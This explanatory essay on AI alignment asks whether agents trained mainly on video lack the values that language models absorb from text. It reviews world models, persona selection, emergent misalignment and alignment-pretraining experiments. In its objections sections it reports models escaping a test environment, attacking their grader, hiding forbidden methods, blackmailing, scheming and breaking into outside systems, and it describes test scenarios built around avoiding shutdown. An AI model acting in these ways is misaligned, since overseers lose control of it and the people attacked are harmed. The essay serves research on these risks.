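# Would AI agents trained mainly on video and sensory data lack the human values that language models absorb from text?

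## How language models and video-trained agents learn, and where values could enter

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game from the screen or a robot arm that clears a table. Large language models, the best-known AI systems today, learn by predicting human writing, and engineers increasingly turn them into agents. Other researchers train agents mainly on video, sensor readings and interaction with the physical world. The difference matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend and respect what people value. Human writing is full of praise, blame, promises and excuses, so a model must learn a good deal about them to predict it well. Footage of people cooking shows what they do but contains much less commentary on it.

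### Predicting text, earning rewards, choosing actions

A language model learns in two broad phases. During the opening phase, pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of data, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the process. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises

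$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Take the sentence "She found the wallet and gave it back to its", with the last word missing. A model that puts a high probability on "owner" does well. Doing well across billions of sentences requires grammar, some facts about wallets, and some grasp of what people do with lost property. Nobody has to label anything, because the next word is its own answer key. Learning to predict hidden or future parts of the data in this way goes by the name of self-supervised learning.

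A pretrained model will continue any kind of text, including insults and bad medical advice. Post-training shapes it into an assistant. For example, people might compare two answers to a question about treating a burn, and further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward signal. A Minecraft agent rewarded for each iron pickaxe learns to repeat the sequences of moves that produced them. RL does not separate good ways of earning the reward from bad ones unless someone designs the reward to distinguish them.

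Two further terms come from robotics. A policy is the part of an agent that maps what it observes to what it does; in a self-driving car, it turns camera images and a destination into steering and braking. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action, such as what the car's cameras will show a moment from now if it brakes. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, write a one-step world model as

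$$y_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action under consideration, and $y_{t+1}$ the predicted next observation or state. They insist that a world model is not yet a controller. Something else has to pick the action, and an agent's values, if it has any, show up in how it picks.

### Predicting video

Video also provides its own training targets. Researchers hide part of a clip, or its later frames, and train a model to fill the gap. They disagree about what the model should predict. One approach, used by the VideoMAE models, is to reconstruct the hidden pixels. Video generators are trained on a related task, turning random noise into plausible footage. But many pixels are both unpredictable and unimportant, so a model that has to reconstruct a meadow uses capacity on the position of each blade of grass.

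The V-JEPA models, which researchers at Meta built on a proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, predict an abstract summary of the hidden part instead. An encoder network turns the visible part of a clip into lists of numbers, its representation. A predictor network takes these, together with markers for where the gaps are, and guesses the numbers that an encoder would produce for the hidden patches. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, state the objective as

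$$\min \; \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1.$$

In this formula, $x$ is the masked clip, $y$ the original, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\Delta$ the gap markers. The double bars add up the absolute differences. $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated average of the encoder's past weights, and "sg" means that training does not adjust that side of the comparison. Without the averaging and "sg", the encoder could satisfy the objective by giving every clip the same representation.

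Such a representation keeps whatever helps predict the rest of the scene, such as the path of a falling cup, but not the grain of the table, which hardly helps. It should also keep a person's purpose to the extent that this makes their next movement easier to predict, but the objective doesn't reward representing the purpose any further.

It is less clear than it seemed in early 2025 whether predicting summaries works better than predicting pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, showed models pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, and measured which clip produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA, which predicts summaries, picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one benchmark but only 66% and 62% on two others, while a pixel-predicting model and two large language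 models with video input stayed near chance. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, instead trained small classifiers on the models' frozen internal features. V-JEPA scored higher than the pixel-predicting VideoMAE on one benchmark (95.0% against 91.9%) and lower on the other (64.7% against 73.9%). They concluded that the benchmark and the type of classifier mattered much more than any simple ranking of training objectives. Since the models also differed in their training data, neither comparison isolates the effect of the objective. It would therefore be rash to argue from these results about falling and vanishing objects that one kind of video prediction must capture more of the human world than another.

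### Four ways to get an agent out of video

The most direct route adds a planner to a predictive model and gives the planner a goal. Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than 1 million hours of internet video and a million still images, without language supervision. Much of the video shows people doing things on purpose, in YouTube tutorials, short clips of everyday actions, and general YouTube footage filtered to resemble existing collections of human activity. The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on top of it, V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned"), using less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm under human remote control. The recordings included failures, and the team left out any information about the task, the reward or whether an attempt had worked. The predictor learned to predict the next frame's representation from the current frame's representation,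 the gripper's position, and the action, meaning the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

To make the robot do something, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the action sequence $a_{1:T}$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $s_k$ is the gripper's current state, $z_k$ the representation of the current camera image, $z_g$ the representation of the goal picture, and $P$ now the action-conditioned predictor. It samples many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps those that end nearest the goal, samples again around them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the opening action of the winning sequence before the whole search starts over. With 800 samples and ten rounds, each action took 16 seconds to plan. On arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing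 to the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, though for these tasks the team also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages.

The planning rule measures only how far the predicted scene is from a goal picture. If the shortest path knocked over a glass, the accident would affect that measurement only as far as it made the predicted scene differ from the picture. Any judgement about which pictures are worth bringing about is left to the person who supplies them.

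In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used RL inside a learned world model to train Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent. Their data was 2,541 hours of gameplay that hired players had recorded along with their mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained the world model to predict the game. They then added a policy, which learned to copy the players on 20 tasks, and a reward model, which learned to predict when a task had succeeded. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, with RL rewarding predicted success and no contact with the real game. During this practice, a frozen copy of the human-imitating policy served as a behavioural prior, a policy learned from human behaviour that later training stays close to. The training objective included a penalty, with a weight of 0.3, for drifting away from that copy. The penalty is meant to keep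 the agent's behaviour sensible in the game, but it is also the clearest example among these systems of human behaviour limiting optimisation.

Dreamer 4 also suggests why developers might want to build agents this way. Hafner and colleagues compared it with a policy that started from Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, and learned to copy the same players. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes, against 11% for the Gemma policy, and found a diamond in 0.7%. With action records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model kept over 80% of the accuracy gained by having all of them. This evidence comes from one game and concerns skill rather than conduct. If it carries over to robots, though, developers would have an economic incentive to use enormous amounts of silent video and a little interaction data.

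Another way to deal with missing action records is to guess the actions and train an agent to imitate them. An inverse dynamics model infers which action someone took between two observations; from two screenshots of a game, it might infer that the player moved the mouse left and clicked. OpenAI's Video PreTraining labelled 270,000 hours of YouTube Minecraft footage this way and trained a policy to imitate the inferred actions. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) extracted player actions from 40,000 hours of video of more than 1,000 games and trained a single policy to imitate them. On games outside its training data, the policy's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A variant replaces real actions with learned "latent actions" that account for the change between frames, though these must still be mapped onto a particular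 body, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. In each case, the agent starts with human behaviour or a reconstruction of it.

World action models, finally, predict future video and the robot's actions together. Cascaded versions generate the video and then use a separate inverse dynamics model to read off the actions. Errors in the imagined frames then pass straight into the movements, and the quality of the movements never trains the video generator, which is why the field has shifted towards joint models, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe their joint model, DreamZero, with the decomposition

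$$p(o_{\text{future}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, c, q) = p(o_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, c, q)\; p(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{future}}, q),$$

where $o$ is video, $a$ the actions, $c$ a written instruction and $q$ the robot's own state. The instruction appears only in the video term. It affects which future the model predicts, and the actions follow from that future. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SWAM*, wired their model in much the same way: the part that produces actions has no direct access to the text and receives it only through the video part. Whatever human meaning the words carry therefore has to pass through a prediction of what the scene will look like.

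### How much text each system takes in

An agent is text-light if its knowledge and behaviour come mainly from video, sensors and interaction, with little or no human writing. Few video-trained agents are free of human writing, which gets in by several routes.

| Main route for text | System | What it learns from | Where the text enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | V-JEPA 2-AC (Assran and colleagues) | Over 1 million hours of video, under 62 hours of robot data | Nowhere; the goals are pictures |
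| None | Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues) | 2,541 hours of Minecraft play | Nowhere; a code number stands for each task |
| Captions | SWAM (Zhou and colleagues) | About 47,000 hours of general, first-person, handheld-gripper and robot video | Descriptions of the videos, on top of a pretrained video generator; instructions when it runs |
| Text instructions | DreamZero (Ye and colleagues) | About 500 hours of robot data, on top of a pretrained video generator | An instruction for each task |
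| Language-model backbone | Gemma 3 policy (Hafner and colleagues) | Minecraft play, on top of a pretrained model of images and text | In the weights, before any game data |

The rows in the table overlap somewhat. SWAM and DreamZero start from Wan, a video generator. Such generators learn to associate descriptions with footage, so DreamZero learns indirectly from captions. The Gemma 3 policy is a vision-language-action model, a robot-style policy built on a pretrained model of images and text. As Ye and colleagues point out, such models can follow the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because they learned who she is from web data, but they fail to untie a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated it. Assran and colleagues also attached the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model to answer questions about video, and that version belongs in the bottom row. Hafner and colleagues remark that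 text could easily replace their code numbers.

Only V-JEPA 2-AC and Dreamer 4 were clearly trained with little text. V-JEPA 2-AC moves objects on a table, and Dreamer 4 plays one video game, Minecraft. On this evidence, any claim about an agent trained with little text that is broadly competent in human settings is an extrapolation from these systems. Even in these two systems, human choices shaped the training, since people selected the footage, steered the robot arm, and decided which events in Minecraft count as success.

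### What a value prior may contain

A value prior is a system's tendencies towards some conduct and away from other conduct before anyone trains it for a task. The text prior is the value prior that a language model gets from predicting human writing, with its concepts, norms and characters. People who describe a model as "having human values" tend to conflate several things that a value prior may contain, and a model can have some without the others.

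A system may contain concepts of what people value, meaning internal representations that distinguish a gift from a theft or teasing from cruelty. Later training or instructions can use these distinctions, but having the concepts does not mean the system will act on them.

A model trained on video may contain predictions of what people do, and V-JEPA 2 has some of these. Assran and colleagues trained a small classifier on the frozen model to predict a cook's next action one second ahead, using footage filmed from the cook's viewpoint. The correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. A prediction that someone will wash the sink treats that person as part of the environment and has no direct effect on what the model itself does.

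A system may also have dispositions to act, meaning tendencies to do certain things when it has a choice. The third recipe, copying inferred actions, trains these dispositions directly, but they are those of people playing video games. V-JEPA 2-AC has almost none, because its actions depend on the goal picture. Dreamer 4 gets its dispositions partly from the players and partly from the reward.

Prediction and action are hard to separate in a language model because they take the same form, so any sentence the model can predict is also one it can say. This is output-space imitation, in which a system is trained to predict the same kind of thing it outputs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on this, proposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. A video model predicts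 frames, which a robot cannot carry out, so another component has to turn the predictions into movement. The designer of that component influences whose behavior the robot adopts.

An agent trained on little text might therefore lack the concepts, the predictions or the dispositions. Demonstrations, rewards or a modest amount of captioning might supply one of these without supplying another. For example, a care robot with no concept of humiliation could not interpret an instruction not to humiliate a patient. A robot that has the concept but no disposition to avoid humiliating people will follow the instruction, but only if someone thinks to give it.

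## The case that human text gives language models much of their alignment

Language models seem to learn both the concept of humiliation and at least some tendency not to inflict it from human writing. Optimists about alignment think this is why chatbots have been easier to steer than many people feared. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* makes the general argument. Older worries about advanced AI often involved a system that learns how the world works and then pursues an objective someone has written down for it. Such a system could understand human values perfectly well and still ignore them, like the machine in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Developers instead built systems that imitate vast amounts of human writing, then adjusted them with feedback. According to the essay, the writing already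 gives a model a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help differs from harm, so post-training selects from what the model has already learned and doesn't have to create it.

People call this view "alignment by default". The essay accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, and claims only that models trained to predict human text will tend to come out partly aligned. This claim is about what a model does when nobody is pushing it towards harm, not what a malicious user can get it to do.

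The argument starts from the fact that a model has to understand how promises and excuses work to predict what people write. The essay goes further and suggests that a system whose whole skill is using such conventions may be unable to remain indifferent to them. This is the weakest step, because an actor can play saints and murderers equally well without being a saint. The essay replies that a model able to simulate the full range of human judgement at least gives post-training something to work with. The case then depends on how post-training uses that ability.

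### How prediction could produce a character

The persona selection model is the most developed answer. Marks and colleagues begin with a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before post-training. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David puts his own ambitions first and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda believes. Continuing forum arguments and political speeches requires similar representations. The model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and the AIs of science fiction.

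Developers can get a crude assistant out of such a model without any further training. They format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps preceded by some sample conversations in which the Assistant behaves well, and the model continues with what a helpful assistant would probably write. Post-training then changes the weights, but Marks and colleagues think it mainly refines who the Assistant is. They treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If a certain sort of character would be likely to give this answer to this request, that character gains weight. In the notation of probability theory, the idea comes to

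$$P(c \mid D) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c),$$

where $c$ is a candidate character, $P(c)$ is the weight that pretraining gave it, and $D$ is the set of training examples, each with a request $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat post-training as nothing but an update of this kind. The formula does capture the direction in which they expect a model to move.

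If this view is right, traits come in bundles. Human writing links being patient with a confused customer to not cheating them. A trainer who rewards the patience will tend to select a character who also doesn't cheat, even if no training example included a chance to cheat. That would explain how limited post-training can produce reasonable conduct in situations nobody anticipated.

### Evidence from training that spreads

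Bundles can also work against the developer, and those cases provide the best evidence for them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, which nobody had trained it to do. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training raises the weight the model gives to malicious characters.

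Suppose, for illustration, that a model assigns a 90% probability to a helpful Assistant, 8% to a careless one and 2% to a malicious one, and that these characters have a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of putting a security hole into a given program. After a single insecure example, the model's probabilities become 33%, 30% and 37%, making the malicious character the most likely. But if the user had asked for insecure code, all three would be about equally likely to supply it, and the model's probabilities would hardly change. Experiments in 2025 fit this prediction. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but with prompts that explicitly requested it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They call this technique inoculation prompting.

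The persona account deserves some suspicion because it was offered after the result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if the models had stayed harmless, a defender of the account might have claimed that as a success too. One reply is that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since the model supplies a vulnerability every time, for no apparent reason. Another result is harder to explain without the persona account. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names and old facts appear together in books and papers from that time, and the model can hardly have learned the connection anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to insecure code, because no reward ever connected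 security holes with world domination.

Researchers have also looked for these characters inside the models. They often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model, and they could increase or reduce the misalignment by turning the feature up or down. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which the Assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The axis already exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters of that type.

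Marks and colleagues caution that features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features it learns later, in which case researchers would mostly find the carried-over ones. One study did find features specific to post-trained models, though they made up less than 1% of the total.

If language models get their values from human text, models from different developers should organise values in similar ways. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models from two families, Olmo and Qwen. For each of 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, it compared a model's internal activity on answers that supported the value with its activity on answers that opposed it, to map which values lie close together. The maps from different models and training methods had an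 average correlation of 0.84. Common web text would explain this, although similar network designs might contribute. The maps also predicted, with a correlation of about 0.45, how training a model on one value would shift its adherence to the others. Comparing the written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing (0.05), so the links between values in the models don't always match what a reader of the descriptions would expect.

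### Changing the text

These studies leave the pretraining text unchanged. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed it in *Alignment Pretraining*, the closest thing to a controlled test of the claim. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly web text, and varied only what the text contained about AI. One version got the unaltered text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. In one version's documents, the AI chose the aligned action and explained why it had avoided the alternative, while in the other's it chose the misaligned action.

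The team then asked the models, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or make it look compliant while secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The misaligned option always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the documents' effect would carry over.

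| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Their effect also held on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't merely memorised the right answers. All four versions then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on examples of aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on unaltered text. Surprisingly, the version trained on examples of misaligned AIs was also less misaligned than the unaltered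 one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Timing made only a small difference. Among the post-trained models, the misalignment rate was 15.2% when the good documents were added only in the final 1% of base training, and 13.2% when they were present throughout.

The starting figure of 45% is less encouraging for alignment by default. Random choice would give the misaligned option 50% of the time, so ordinary human writing had given this model only a slight lean towards the aligned one. This may be partly because the model is small by current standards and the misaligned options are tempting by design. The gains from filtering also suggest that much of what people write about AI encourages misaligned choices. But even the filtered model chose the misaligned option in 31% of the article questions, and the large improvement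 came from text about how AI systems in particular behave. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model behaves like the characters it has read about, but weaker evidence that the general decency in human writing carries over to an AI character on its own.

The study by Tice and colleagues also has practical limits. It tests models on single multiple-choice questions, not long tasks with tools. The post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that now dominates agent training. Because of cost, the researchers did not repeat the runs with different random starting points. They also found that the good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

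How long such lessons last seems to depend on the amount of training text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach compassion for animals to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Some copies learned from question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gives compassionate answers. Others learned from about 3,000 synthetic reports and policy papers that presented attention to welfare as part of doing a job well, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the document-trained model scored 77% and the other 40%, and the effect extended to compassion for humans. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, which confounds the comparison. The lead vanished after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training, though Brazilek and Tidmarsh elsewhere describe the effect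 as surviving later training. They used about 5 million tokens of documents, while even the late additions in the experiment by Tice and colleagues came to 500 million.

Base models also contain a good deal of moral knowledge that they don't show when someone simply asks. In Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, the material was a set of short claims about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, and the models had to label each one true or false. No human labels were available to the method, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. Its main ingredient is the score

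$$\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \neq i}\big),$$

which is high when the model finds each label $y_i$ easy to predict from its claim $x_i$ and all the other labelled claims. A penalty discourages contradictions. Asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance. With the search, all four base models agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time, which beat chatbots that had been through post-training. Common-sense morality was easiest, with Mistral 7B rising from 67% to 96%. Weighing up which of two outcomes was more pleasant remained hard, and Llama 3.1 8B only went from 52% to 60%.

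This is evidence that the models learn moral concepts, but not that they act on them. Much of the material also consists of judgements by English-speaking crowdworkers and Reddit users, so a model that agrees with it is agreeing with those groups. Still, Alizadeh and colleagues show that pretraining on text alone can supply the moral distinctions that post-training then uses.

All of these experiments compare models trained on different bodies of human writing, and none includes a model trained without text. Even the filtered model that Tice and colleagues built learned from more than 450 billion tokens of human prose. The Cosmos Institute's essay says it would count against its view if developers could align an agent trained on no human content, with no language, demonstrations or human reward signals, as readily as they align a language model. Nobody in this literature has tried this, and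 some researchers expect any good world model to develop human concepts whatever data it is trained on. Until someone tries it, the evidence supports the claim that text is one effective source of values, but doesn't establish that it is the only one.

### Objections

Language models learn from the cheats, bullies and schemers of human literature as well as from its kind people, and the Cosmos Institute essay accepts that they "inherit all of us". In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had broken out of a restricted environment during testing, tried to attack the program that was grading its work, and sometimes hidden its use of a forbidden method. The essay interprets this as the behaviour of a desperate professional, not an alien intelligence. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal patterns corresponding to emotions, which come largely from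 pretraining. Increasing the "desperate" pattern made the model blackmail people more often in a test. The essay argues that if the failures are human, the remedies are too: clearer instructions, better review and incentives that reward honest reports of partial failure.

This reply weakens the theory, because if human text explains both good conduct and bad, the theory rules out very little. The main evidence against it would be models behaving in ways that no human or fictional character would, and there are some signs of that. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself in a talk in December 2025, pointed to transcripts from OpenAI's research on scheming in which a model deciding whether to cheat kept repeating odd phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". He finds it plausible that AI motives will turn out strange, but he also stresses a difference from evolution,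 to which pessimists compare AI training. Evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness, a concept they didn't have and so couldn't aim at, whereas language models have concepts such as goodness and honesty, and training can attach motives to them. Carlsmith adds that anyone who took early chatbots' alarming outbursts as bad news should take the later absence of such outbursts as good news.

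A more serious worry concerns systems that surpass human ability. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Bostock (2026) accepts the premises of the persona account but argues that it still fails for these systems. Pretraining text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so as RL pushes a model beyond human ability, the model has to extrapolate how a kind and honest character would behave when faced with choices no human has ever had to consider. Bostock expects the results to diverge from human values because people extend their values to new situations by reflecting and learning in a particular way, and RL on programming and mathematics problems works quite differently.

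Some readers of the post replied that a model never reaches a moment when it discovers it is superintelligent and has to guess again who it is, and that the motives strengthened by post-training would mostly persist. Others pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no wiser example to copy either. Carlsmith argues that the values don't have to extrapolate perfectly if developers want systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them, rather than benevolent rulers. These replies make the worry less serious, but they don't show that the extrapolation will go well. They also apply only to systems that get their abilities by imitating people, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes doesn't expect future AI to work that way.

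Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an assistant's agency, meaning its pursuit of goals, comes from the persona. They describe two extreme views. In the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the character it simulates. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant as a mask. In between, a model might learn a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, if developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might try one persona after another until the user stayed, even though no persona had that goal.

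One experiment shows that the preferences post-training gives the Assistant can also affect text the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. The user would give the Assistant an easy probability problem on heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water on tails. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The cause could be a shoggoth, meaning an agent behind the Assistant with preferences of its own, or a simulation that has come to favour the Assistant's traits everywhere. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence shows which explanation is right.

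The prior that a language model learns from human text is most likely to give way under heavy reinforcement learning (RL). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents built on their language models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents and judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. This could be human-like behaviour, like that of a student who breaks into the examiner's office, or it could be an optimiser chasing a score, since RL can erode the prior as well as build on it. The incidents fit both readings, but they show that a text prior, together with the post-training of the time, was not enough to keep capable agents within bounds.

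Post-training doesn't have to produce a persona. Marks and colleagues note that RL from a random starting point has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, whose agency can't have come from characters in a text. They expect language models to reuse the personas they learned from text because that is the easiest way to fit the training, since assistants answer in ordinary language, as a knowledgeable and decent person might. This tendency would weaken if training required things that no such person could do, like interpreting raw industrial sensor data or directly running hundreds of factories. Marks and colleagues saw no such weakening during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but the assistants they observed still worked mostly in words. A robot trained mainly on video would have to produce motor commands, which characters in a text can't demonstrate, and it would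 have seen little text.

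## The case that an agent can understand people without sharing their aims

An agent trained on a million hours of video would know a great deal about people, since it could hardly predict what happens in a street or a kitchen otherwise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that such knowledge would not make an agent kind. By "ruthless sociopath" he means an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He uses "sociopath" as an aid to intuition, not as a diagnosis.

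Byrnes writes about "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could invent a science or build up a company using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He expects it to be a kind of "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning agent. A learned critic estimates how good the world model's predicted outcomes would be, an actor proposes actions the critic is likely to score highly, and rewards correct the critic over time. He expects the system's safety problems to resemble those of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, more than those of a chatbot. His argument isn't specifically about video models, but training on video is one way to get the world model. Byrnes has also argued that LeCun's plan for autonomous machines, which the V-JEPA models grew out of, has an unsolved alignment problem.

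### Where competent behaviour comes from

An AI that acted at random would never build a successful company, so an AI that builds one must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. The AI can learn what skilled people do in many situations and imitate them, or it can search for actions that bring about some result, which he calls consequentialism. Planning searches in advance, as when someone pictures a hot pot and puts on oven mitts. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches through experience, as when someone burns a hand and leaves the stove alone afterwards. Byrnes thinks human competence comes from planning and RL, while language models get nearly all of theirs from imitation.

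He illustrates the claim about language models with "somewhat-made-up" probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The last column, calculated from his figures, gives the gain in bits, $\log_2(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})$, which is the number of times the probability doubled.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
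| Random starting weights | $10^{-50}$ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RL on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RL on problems with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement. Byrnes has some evidence too. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he described a paper that found RL-trained models rarely solve a problem that the base model couldn't solve in a thousand attempts. That would make RL worth about ten bits. He added that researchers outside the big companies may not know the companies' best methods.

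The calculation is less useful for explaining conduct than skill. Much of the 156 bits must go toward learning to write sentences and mathematical notation. For a model that can already write both an honest proof and a convincing fake, choosing between them might take only a few bits, so a small amount of later training could greatly affect how it behaves. The experiments in which training on insecure code made a model broadly malicious suggest that this can happen.

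Byrnes believes language models get their decent conduct from the same source as their skill, which is imitating people. Human desires and habits underlie human behaviour, so a model that copies the behaviour picks up something like them too. He pictures a pretrained model's behaviour as a mixture of niceness that stays nice, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and a lot of incoherent or grumpy output. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent part but can't distinguish the two kinds of niceness. RL that rewards only success then favours the treacherous kind. The proportions are his guess, but this account at least predicted more cheating as developers used more RL, and the break-ins of summer 2026 are consistent with it. A brain-like AGI trained without imitation wouldn't start with any niceness, so its conduct would have to come from its rewards.

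### What an observer learns from a queue

Suppose the agent sees Ahmed standing in a queue. It learns that Ahmed wants something and believes he will get it by queuing, that he receives an ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. It now knows that it could queue too, and what would happen if it did. In Byrnes's terms, these are all facts about what is, not what ought to be, so they don't make the agent want to queue unless it already wants ice cream.

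Decision theory offers a compact way to write this down. An agent that plans chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid a)\, U(s),$$

where $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s$, and $U(s)$ is how much the agent values that situation. Watching Ahmed improves $p$ and leaves $U$ as it was. Byrnes compares it to watching a river go over a waterfall, which teaches the viewer about falling water without creating any wish to jump. Ahmed is more informative than a river, but for an agent of this sort he is still just more data.

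Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. Byrnes therefore accepts that such an agent would understand people very well, and it may need that understanding to manipulate them. Proof that video models represent human intentions in fine detail would not count against his argument.

Byrnes thinks the idea seems strange because most people can't look at an ice cream queue without reacting to the people in it. They notice that someone looks sad and feel sorry for him, or decide that only losers eat ice cream at that hour. He attributes these reactions to inborn drives to fit in and to care what others feel. People then assume that anyone who understands others must react similarly. Byrnes mentions well-meaning psychologists who tried to teach empathy to psychopaths and only made them better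 at faking it.

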